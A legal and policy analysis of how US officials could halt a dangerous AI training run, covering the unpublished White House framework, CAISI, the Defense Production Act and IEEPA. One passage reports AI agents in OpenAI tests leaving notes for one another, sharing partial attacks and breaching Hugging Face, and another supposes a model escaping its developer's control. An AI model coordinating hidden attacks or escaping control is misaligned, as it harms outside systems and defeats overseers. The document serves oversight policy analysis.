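The White House says it completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The order classifies the hacking benchmarks but not the framework. Even so, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the document with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). They did not let the companies scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The White House had still not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know.

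The known details of the framework come from people who attended the briefings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

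During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the framework restricts internal use, which many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked. But it would restrict the use of a model nearly ready for launch, and the developer could keep training the next one.

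Keeping the benchmark questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them. The reason for keeping the timetable and the confidentiality terms secret is less clear. People in the industry told Semafor that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer because they don't know enough about the process (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

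### CAISI's silence on American models

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of that story. On 26 June, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish where possible. In August, Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked Lutnick to justify blocking the reports. Both letters rely on press accounts, so they do not independently confirm the instruction, and no official text of it is public.

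CAISI's later output suggests that any ban was partial or short-lived. NIST's publication list shows that the institute released assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, after the reported instruction. The list includes no new review of an American company's model, although CAISI tested both GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's safeguards that summer. Officials may have always meant to exempt Chinese models, or they may have relaxed the instruction.

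CAISI's assessments of Chinese models also weaken the argument that publishing risk findings would help attackers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reported that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Readers can learn from this roughly how dangerous the model is without learning how to attack a computer. CAISI has more reason to be careful with American models because developers share trade secrets with it, but it could withhold those and still publish its conclusion.

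Secrecy damages the proposed design because a finding is supposed to restrain a president as well as support an order. Other experts can check a published finding, and Congress can ask why the president ignored it. If the finding stays secret, the public could not tell whether a president had halted a critic's training run on thin evidence or ignored strong evidence against a friendly company. A judge could read a classified finding in private, but would struggle to assess its quality if the developer's experts could not respond. CAISI could publish its conclusion, the type of danger and how confident it is, and show the test methods only to the developer and the court.

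Publication would be especially valuable while CAISI's leadership is so unstable, because a published finding would at least be harder for a new director to suppress. According to Khanna's letter, the administration ousted one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

### Is it licensing in fact?

Critics on both left and right say the government now effectively licenses advanced models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited launch, calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the argument in more detail. Officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, much as a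 licensing authority would. They don't need to make explicit threats, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

The White House replies that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". Some evidence supports this. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the Anthropic letter, so fear of a similar letter cannot explain all of its cooperation. Altman said afterwards that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

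Both sides have a point, but only a real license requirement makes it illegal to go ahead without permission. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking the order. An analysis in Just Security concludes that the administration could not have made preclearance mandatory without a statute, and that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt. This distinction may matter little to a company that wants the government's goodwill for its next launch, but it matters a great deal in the test case, where the developer has already refused to stop.

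### When a request becomes coercion

The Constitution limits how far officials can pressure private parties to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, and police officers visited the distributors to check how they had responded. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributors were formally free to ignore the lists.

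The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which oversees insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had offered to go easy on regulatory violations at Lloyd's, the insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticize and persuade, but they may not threaten government action in order to punish or suppress speech. To tell persuasion from a threat, courts consider the official's words, tone and power over the listener, how the listener understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

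On the known facts, OpenAI would have had a difficult case. Although Lutnick had power over its exports and had just used it against a competitor, no published account describes an official threatening OpenAI, and the company felt free to criticize the process in public. Officials could also say they wanted to keep hacking tools from criminals, not to suppress anyone's views. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting access to a model would be a prior restraint, a form of advance censorship that courts rarely allow. If judges agreed, a threat meant to delay a launch would be easier to challenge.

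A request to pause training is further from speech, because training has no audience and produces weights, which Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect. Officials could probably warn a developer that its finished model would face export controls if they had legal grounds for those controls. The answer would change if the developer could show that the officials really wanted to punish it for criticizing the president. Insurance contracts aren't speech either, but Vullo allegedly used them to suppress the NRA's advocacy.

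A developer with no free-speech claim would struggle to get into court. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets companies challenge only final agency action, which must have legal consequences, and a mere request has none. Even officials who coerce a company unlawfully may avoid paying damages. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's damages claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

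### Whether the review comes early enough

The order's review could begin during training, because a developer can ask about a model that is still under development. But Nolan reports that officials told companies in August to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints. A review on this timetable will usually produce a finding only after the training run has ended. Waiting may make sense for judging a product, since developers often add safeguards late and a model's abilities can change before launch.

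Such a review can miss what happens in earlier testing, as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows. Two of the company's researchers traced the incident back to early May, when AI agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial attacks and divided up the work. Nolan still described the model as unreleased on 6 August, so a 30-day review before its public launch could not have started until July.

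In the test case, the developer has no plans to release its model, so the 30-day window would never open. If the danger concerned hacking, officials could ask the NSA for a second opinion and use it to press the developer again. They could do this immediately, without a statute or a judge's approval, but the developer could lawfully refuse again.

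## The Defense Production Act

In the test case, the developer can refuse a request to pause, and it can comply with an export rule while its American staff continue training. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president give American companies orders about work they do at home, and willfully disobeying such an order is a crime. Congress passed the Act early in the Korean War to get metals and machinery to the armed forces ahead of civilian buyers. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act provide for orders to stop production, so a government lawyer looking for a way to halt a training run would certainly consider it, even though a law for obtaining goods looks like a poor basis for stopping work.

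The Act once let the president requisition property. President Truman did not rely on that power when he seized the steel mills, and Justice Black noted that the government admitted it had not met the Act's conditions for doing so. Congress let the power lapse in 1953. Three of the original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president direct production, and Title III lets him pay for more of it with loans, purchases and grants. Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry date, a power to demand information and the separate system for reviewing foreign investment.

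### Priorities and allocations

Section 101 sets out the main powers in Title I. Under the priority power, the president can require companies to perform contracts that he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others, and to accept such contracts if they are able to perform them (statutory text, GovInfo). A government buyer marks an order with a priority rating, and the supplier must deliver on time even if other customers have to wait. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to a government audit cited in Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

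The allocation power is broader and much less familiar. It lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities on whatever terms and to whatever extent he thinks national defense requires. The Act's definition of facilities covers almost every building except farms, churches and homes, so it includes data centers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, described the clause as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The government used the power in the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories, and in the COVID-19 pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Baker found little other use of it since the 1950s, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

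The president must make two extra findings before using section 101 to control the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would disrupt civilian supply enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as conditions on any use of Title I, but the statute's wording applies them to controls on general distribution. An order to one developer would probably not need them, though an order covering every large AI data center in the country might.

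Presidents have delegated most of their authority under the Act. A 2012 executive order gives the commerce secretary responsibility for materials, services and facilities that do not belong to a more specialized department, which presumably includes computing. Before Commerce acts, another official must determine in writing that the program it wants to support is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The defense secretary does this for military programs, the energy secretary for energy programs and the homeland security secretary for most others. CAISI has no formal role, but any of these officials could rely on its risk findings.

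### What counts as national defense

The Act defines national defense broadly, to cover military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

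The Act's broad definition of "national defense" helps a government that wants to stop a training run. If CAISI found that the half-trained model could break into the control systems of power stations, officials could describe a halt as protecting critical infrastructure. If the model could help someone make a pathogen, they could cite homeland security, which under the Act includes preventing terrorist attacks. A finding that the model might escape its developer's control would be harder to fit under the definition, unless CAISI explained what the escaped model was likely to damage.

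Judges rarely second-guess a president about what national defense requires, and they would be especially reluctant if the government's own specialists had documented the danger. The developer would do better to argue that preventing a danger is not enough. Title I lets the president promote national defense only by prioritizing contracts or allocating resources, so the government would still have to present the halt as one or the other.

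### The reporting duty of 2023

The government has used the DPA on AI developers once, to obtain information. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from "any person" when necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The information generally stays confidential.

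President Biden relied on this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.2 directed Commerce to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, the most powerful models. The interim threshold was 10^26 computing operations for a training run, more than any developer was publicly known to have used at the time. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. In 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

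Republicans had called the duty overreach, as Rozenshtein notes. The complaint had a legal basis, because section 705 exists to help the government run the rest of the Act, which concerns production. A demand for safety-test results looks more like the start of AI regulation than a survey of what American industry can supply. Commerce answered that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether industry could supply reliable ones. That answer is at least plausible, because the Act allows demands for information to assess industry's ability to support national defense. No court ruled on it before the order was revoked.

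The reporting duty would have made CAISI less dependent on developers for news of a training run. If the duty were revived, the government could learn of every large run in advance, and Commerce could pass the reports to CAISI's researchers. Commerce might also demand access to a checkpoint under its power to inspect property and records, though the developer would object that weights are neither books nor papers and that CAISI wanted them for safety research. But the 2023 order gave officials no power to act on what they learned, so a company could have reported a frightening test result and kept training.

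### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to take the DPA much further. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in a January memorandum Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He warned that if Anthropic refused, he would use the DPA to compel it.

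Rozenshtein argued that the lawfulness of such an order would depend on what Hegseth demanded. If he wanted the same Claude without the contract limits, the government could say it was asking for an existing product on different terms. Anthropic would have replied that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause slightly favored the government on this question. If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, the result would look much more like a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow the president to demand.

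According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe the government can make a company accept orders for things it does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. Commerce's regulation partly supports him, because it normally allows a company to reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. The major questions doctrine would also make the government's case harder. The Supreme Court had recently struck down most of the administration's emergency tariffs, which made broad readings of old statutes look riskier.

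An order to halt training would not require a company to supply any product, existing or new. This helps the government in one respect, because the order would not compel anyone to write code or express a view. Retraining a model to the Pentagon's specification, by contrast, would force engineers to build something they objected to, and Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic could have argued that it was being made to express values it rejects. But Rozenshtein also concludes that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product. Since the government would not be buying anything under a halt order, it would have to rely on the allocation clause alone and explain what it was allocating.

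The threat also showed that an official might not need a clear legal answer to pressure a company. Anthropic could have complied under protest and asked a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. But refusing would have risked criminal penalties, and other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Baker observes of the Act in general that "the availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a company to agree. The dispute later moved to the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so no court decided what the DPA allowed.

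### Filling the machines with government work

An agency could stop a training run indirectly by placing a rated order large enough to take up all the developer's computing. The developer would have to put its own training aside until it had filled the order. The agency would need to determine in writing that the work supported national defense and find that the developer was capable of doing it. Neither step would require proof that the model was dangerous.

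A developer that does not rent out computing could reject the order on the ground that it does not perform that service, unless Commerce directed otherwise. If the developer sells access to its existing models, the agency could order a huge amount of access instead. But a rated order requires a supplier to rearrange its schedule only as far as necessary to meet the delivery date, so a developer with spare machines, or with time to rent more, could fill the order and keep training.

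The firm that rents computing to the developer would be an easier target, because computing is what it sells. It could give the government the machines the developer was using. The developer could not recover damages for the broken lease, because Section 707 of the Act protects companies from liability for what they do to comply with an order. But the developer would lose only its rented computing, and it would look for a replacement.

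The government would also have to pay for the work with money Congress had provided. Occupying a cluster large enough for advanced training for two months is very expensive. Under the stopgap spending law in force in autumn 2026, agencies could not start projects that had received no funding the year before, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Above all, a judge might ask whether any agency actually wanted the computing. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected as contrived the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. An agency that bought two months of computing just after CAISI's warning, with no earlier plan to use it, would invite the same criticism. Publishing the risk finding would make matters worse by revealing the real reason for the order.

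### Moving computing to another use

Under the allocation power, which does not depend on a purchase, Commerce could order that some or all of the developer's machines go to a more important use, as the government once did with copper. For an order to a single company, Commerce would need the written determination about national defense but probably not the two findings about the civilian market. For an order that controlled advanced chips across the economy, it would need both findings in writing and the president's approval of them.

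Scarcity would be a somewhat plausible reason, since AI companies compete fiercely for chips, but a risk finding would not help prove it. If CAISI reported that a model is good at finding weaknesses in software, that would not show whether the armed forces are short of processors.

The government's case would be much stronger if it had an urgent use for the machines. Suppose CAISI found that the model could discover serious flaws in the software that runs water and power systems. The government might then need a great deal of computing power to find and repair those flaws before someone exploited them. This would be a real program to protect critical infrastructure, and the risk finding would help show why it was necessary. Training would stop because the government was using the machines, so it could resume as soon as the repairs were finished, or sooner if the developer found other machines.

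Without a use of that kind, the government would struggle to call its order an allocation. The Supreme Court considered the limits of a similar power in *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944). Officials had barred a fuel-oil dealer from receiving oil because it had broken wartime rationing rules. The Court upheld the ban, reasoning that officials dividing up a scarce fuel could keep it away from a wasteful distributor. But it added that the case would have been quite different if officials had cut the dealer off for reasons unrelated to allocating oil. A developer could argue that an order halting its training is similarly unrelated to allocation, because the government would be taking away its computing to prevent a model from existing.

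### A directive to stop production

The most direct route is a type of allocation order called a directive, which Commerce's regulations define as an official action that requires a person to take or refrain from certain actions. Under 15 CFR 700.33, a directive can require a company to "stop or reduce production of an item". It can also "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities".

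These words fit a halt order well. The regulations define an item broadly enough to include technical information, processes and services, so a model probably qualifies even before its developer finishes it. Commerce could tell the developer to stop producing the model or forbid it to train in a named data center. It could send a second directive to the company that owns the machines the developer rents. Another type of order in the same section, an allotment, sets the maximum amount of a resource that a company may devote to a particular use. Commerce could use one to cap the computing available for training while letting the company continue to serve its customers.

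The federal government has shut down a lawful industry this way before. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to metals that the war effort needed more. It relied on a wartime allocation clause worded much like the one in the DPA. The mine owners sued for compensation, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing. The wartime clause applied only when defense needs would cause a shortage. Section 101(a) of the DPA omits that condition, so a government lawyer could argue that Congress gave the president a wider power.

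The argument fails because the directive would serve a different purpose. The Board closed the gold mines to use their workers and machinery elsewhere. In the test case, Commerce's aim would be met even if the developer's machines sat idle. A directive is one form in which Commerce communicates an allocation, and a department cannot use a regulation to give itself a power that Congress did not grant. To uphold the directive as an allocation, a court would therefore have to accept that "allocate" includes assigning a resource to no use. Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the court would have to interpret the statute itself and could not defer to Commerce's reading merely because the text is ambiguous.

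The rest of the regulations make Commerce's position worse. The department issued the current allocation rules in 2014 to carry out a law that required procedures for both emergencies and ordinary times, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The policy at the start of those rules reserves allocation for cases where priority orders cannot obtain enough of something for national defense, or where using them would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. It also calls for spreading the burden fairly among suppliers, without making any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. A directive that stopped one developer and left its competitors training would be hard to reconcile with any part of this policy.

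Commerce could reply that Congress deliberately gave the president sweeping power over industry, so the government is not finding a huge power in an obscure clause. That fairly answers part of the major questions argument. But Congress gave the president this power to direct the economy toward what national defense needs. If it also covered products that he considered dangerous, he could close a chemical plant or ban a drug without following the laws that Congress wrote for those decisions. A court would probably want clearer statutory language before accepting that.

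### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. The main powers lapsed on 30 September 2025 and returned in November, when Congress extended them to 30 January 2026. The annual defense act then extended them to 30 September 2026. Haynes Boone explains that during a lapse, agencies cannot place new rated contracts, but companies must still carry out existing ones. The liability protection in section 707 and the foreign-investment review do not expire.

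Congress used a stopgap spending bill to move the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, as set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and the president signed it on 2 September. The administration was still using the Act in October, when it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

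At the end of November, Congress had still not agreed on what would follow. Senators expected another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A longer renewal was also under discussion. In July, the House narrowly passed its annual defense bill, which would extend the DPA through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. That bill still needed agreement with the Senate.

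The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would also extend the Act to 2031. The bill mentions AI only as one of the fields that a new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology would study. The subcommittee would examine how such technologies affect activities essential to national defense and how agencies and industry could use them, but it would have no power to stop anyone from developing them.

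Other parts of the bill would make a halt slightly harder. The president could use Title I only in response to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A president worried about a training run could declare a national emergency, so this requirement would mainly add a public step. The bill as introduced would also limit any control of a material's general distribution to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). These time limits would matter little for a run with two months left. The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing a demand for information from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a leading AI company.

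### The test case under the DPA

If CAISI reports the danger on Monday, a directive could reach the developer before Friday. The homeland security secretary could determine on Tuesday that protecting critical infrastructure requires action, and Commerce could issue the directive on Wednesday. Rated orders would be slower because a supplier ordinarily has at least ten working days to accept or reject one, although the rules allow much shorter deadlines for emergency preparedness.

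The directive would apply to the American staff whom an export rule would not cover. It would cover training on the developer's own machines, and a matching order to the computing firm would cover training on rented machines. The nationality of the staff and shareholders would not matter. If the developer ignored the directive, the government could ask a court to enforce it. The maximum fine is only $10,000, but executives who willfully disobeyed could also go to prison for up to a year.

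The developer would therefore probably stop training and sue at once. It would have better prospects than a company fighting an export-control letter, because the 2018 export law exempts such letters from ordinary judicial review, while the DPA does not appear to exempt Title I orders. The developer could argue, probably successfully, that Commerce had misread the word "allocate" and ignored its own regulations, and it would not have to prove an extreme error.

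The risk finding would matter most while the judge was deciding whether to suspend the directive. The judge would have to weigh the developer's losses against the public interest, and a detailed warning from CAISI might persuade a cautious judge to leave the halt in place for a week or two while the lawyers prepared their arguments. That time would be valuable in an emergency, but the warning would not make the directive lawful. The government's chances would improve considerably if it also had a genuine plan to use the machines for defense work.

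A demand for information would be legally safer. On Monday, Commerce could use section 705 to ask the developer what else it knew about the model, how it protected the weights and when it expected the next stage of training to begin. Commerce would have to connect these questions to the nation's industrial capacity, but it could cite the 2023 reporting duty as a precedent. The answers might strengthen the risk finding, but they would not interrupt the training run.

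The Act's expiry date could also undermine a directive. If the Monday in the test case were 7 December 2026, the Friday would be 11 December, the last day of the Act's current term. The Act preserves contracts and other obligations that people entered into before a lapse. A developer could argue that it had never entered into the directive and was therefore free to resume training on Saturday.

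## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The Defense Production Act lets a president redirect resources, but a court would probably not read it as a power to leave them idle. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) looks more promising here because it includes a power to "prevent or prohibit" the use of property. Presidents have relied on it for almost half a century to freeze the assets of foreign governments, terrorist groups and hackers. But Congress wrote it for foreign dangers and foreign property, so to use it against an American developer's training run, the government would have to show that the threat comes largely from abroad and that a foreigner has an interest in something the developer is using.

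### Declaring the emergency

The Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *International Emergency Economic Powers*, lets the president act only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, economy or foreign policy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the president must declare a national emergency over it. The president may then use the Act only to deal with that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. The president can sign the declaration and the order that relies on it on the same day, without a hearing, a vote in Congress or another agency's consent.

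Congress included the foreign requirement deliberately. IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law that Congress expanded in the 1930s to cover peacetime emergencies and domestic transactions. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, describe how presidents used the older law to limit foreign investment, discourage gold hoarding and put tariffs on imports. Congressional investigators then discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. When Congress wrote IEEPA in response, a House committee explained in its report that the new powers would not extend to purely domestic economic transactions. A developer's lawyers would cite that report, although judges disagree about how much weight such reports deserve.

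### A foreign threat from a domestic model

If CAISI reported that the half-trained model might escape its developer's control, the danger would originate in an American data center, so the president's lawyers would have to describe what foreigners could do with the model to bring it under IEEPA. Foreign customers might use the finished version for cyberattacks, or a foreign intelligence service might steal the weights. Theft is the better argument because the developer in the test case plans no release.

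There is some precedent for declaring an emergency under IEEPA over the risk that foreigners will obtain dangerous AI model weights. After the main export-control law lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology was an unusual and extraordinary threat. He used IEEPA to keep the controls in force, and they rested mainly on that emergency until Congress passed a new export law in 2018. However, Bush used the emergency to limit what could leave the country, not to stop Americans from making anything.

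In October 2023, President Biden used IEEPA to order a rule on AI training, relying on an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The rule would require American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that might be useful for hacking. For American developers, the same executive order relied on the Defense Production Act instead, which suggests that Biden's lawyers saw IEEPA as a law about foreigners.

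Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, declares an emergency over information and communications technology from suppliers that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or directs. It lets the Commerce Department block transactions in that technology that carry an undue risk of sabotage or an unacceptable risk to national security. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable 5 order, the 2019 order's design suits imports, not exports. Commerce might use it against Chinese-made networking equipment in the developer's data center, but probably not against an American company's own model. The president would probably need to declare a new emergency over AI.

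The president would also have to show that the order deals with the threat he declared. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed over drug trafficking, because taxing lawful imports gave him diplomatic leverage but did not deal with the trafficking itself. Higher courts decided the case on other grounds, so the issue remains open. A halt to training would be more directly connected to the threat of theft, since a finished model is worth more to a thief than a half-trained one. The developer could answer that thieves can already steal the latest checkpoint, and that better security would protect it without stopping the run. It could also cite two provisions that Congress later added to the same chapter of the U.S. Code, on economic espionage in cyberspace and the theft of trade secrets, which target the thief rather than the victim.

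Judges rarely question a president's declaration of an emergency, and the government argued in the tariff litigation that courts cannot review one at all. If the president had evidence that a foreign intelligence service was trying to steal a model's weights, the declaration would probably survive a court challenge. The Act's property requirement is a bigger obstacle.

### What counts as a foreign interest

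In an emergency, the president can prohibit almost any dealing in property, including its use, if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in it. The foreigner does not have to be an enemy. Read literally, the law would cover property in which a Norwegian pension fund has an interest.

Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, while it investigated links to terrorism. The charity argued that it was an American corporation and owned its own money. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected that argument. It ruled that the Act covers beneficial interests as well as legal title, and the charity held its funds for the benefit of people abroad.

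The government lost an earlier case, *Centrifugal Casting Machine Co. v. American Bank & Trust Co.* (1992). An Oklahoma company had sold machinery to Iraq and received an advance payment through a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller. After Iraq invaded Kuwait and President George H. W. Bush froze Iraqi assets, the government claimed that Iraq had an interest in the payment. The court disagreed because the bank had paid with its own money, in which Iraq had no property interest. Under this reasoning, a foreigner's involvement in a transaction does not automatically give them an interest in the property.

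Neither decision set a minimum size for the interest, and neither concerned an ordinary company with some foreign investors. The developer's foreign links therefore need separate treatment:

- **Shareholders.** Owning shares in a company does not make someone an owner of its computers, as the Supreme Court explained in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). The Treasury generally treats a company's property as frozen if sanctioned people own at least half of the company, but not if they own less. The president could freeze the foreign investors' shares, and training would continue.
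- **Lenders.** A foreign bank that took the developer's chips as security for a loan has an interest in those chips, and the Treasury's sanctions rules expressly count mortgages and liens. The president could forbid the developer to use them. Paying off the bank might not help, because the same order could forbid the repayment.
- **Customers.** Foreign customers have contracts to use the developer's existing models, which probably give them no interest in the weights of an unfinished one. An order could cut off those customers and the income they bring, but not the run.
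- **Imported chips.** Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but a manufacturer normally keeps no interest in a chip after the buyer has paid for it. The president could block new shipments. This would hurt a developer that was planning a larger run, but not one that already had the machines it needed.

The rented data center raises the same question. If a foreign investor directly owned the building or the machines in it, the president could prohibit the developer from using them. But if an American company with a few foreign shareholders owns them, the government must again rely on its weakest argument.

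Government lawyers could try to avoid this sorting by arguing that any foreign link is enough. But nearly all large American companies have a foreign shareholder, lender or supplier, so on that reading a president who declared an emergency could shut down almost any of them. A broader claim would also make courts more likely to apply the major questions doctrine.

### Learning Resources v. Trump

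In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had used the Act to impose tariffs in 2025, after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and the government argued that this included taxing it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, which uses words such as "duty" and sets strict limits when it delegates that power. He also thought it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs before.

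The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in applying it. They refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine or to relax it merely because tariffs affect foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the Act produced the same result. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, and Kavanaugh would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs at all.

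The decision does not rule out a halt order. Stopping a training run raises no revenue, and the Act lists both "prohibit" and "use", so the government would not have to read an extraordinary power into a mild word like "regulate". The Court also expressly declined to define the full extent of the president's power over imports.

Some of the Court's reasoning would still help the developer. Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the key clause, which together allow 99 actions. She wrote that all of them except the disputed one let the president impose penalties, restrictions or controls on foreign commerce. Roberts made a similar point in a passage that all six justices in the majority joined, describing the verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American developer that trains a model in the United States for its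 own research fits neither description. The Court did not need Roberts's description to decide the case, but a district judge would take it seriously.

The government could not count on the dissenters' votes either. Kavanaugh pointed out that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America. He might accept that fear of foreign theft makes a halt a matter of foreign affairs, and so not apply the major questions doctrine. Even then, the statute as written would require him to find a foreign interest in the property.

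*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a *Harvard Law Review* note of June 2026, argues that presidents increasingly use foreign-affairs laws to rearrange the domestic economy, and that courts should review such orders more strictly by applying the major questions doctrine. Earlier presidents mostly used IEEPA in foreign crises, as when President Carter froze Iranian government assets to help free American hostages. The note accepts that speed, secrecy and expertise can be good reasons to defer to a president in such a crisis. A government halting a dangerous training run could plausibly cite all three, more easily than the tariffs' defenders could. But the order would be directed at an American doing business at home, and the note warns against this domestic use of foreign-affairs laws.

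### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let a president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Lawyers call this the Berman Amendment, after its sponsor in Congress. It passed in 1988 after officials seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 Congress broadened the wording to cover new media such as CD-ROMs and any "format or medium of transmission". A separate exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

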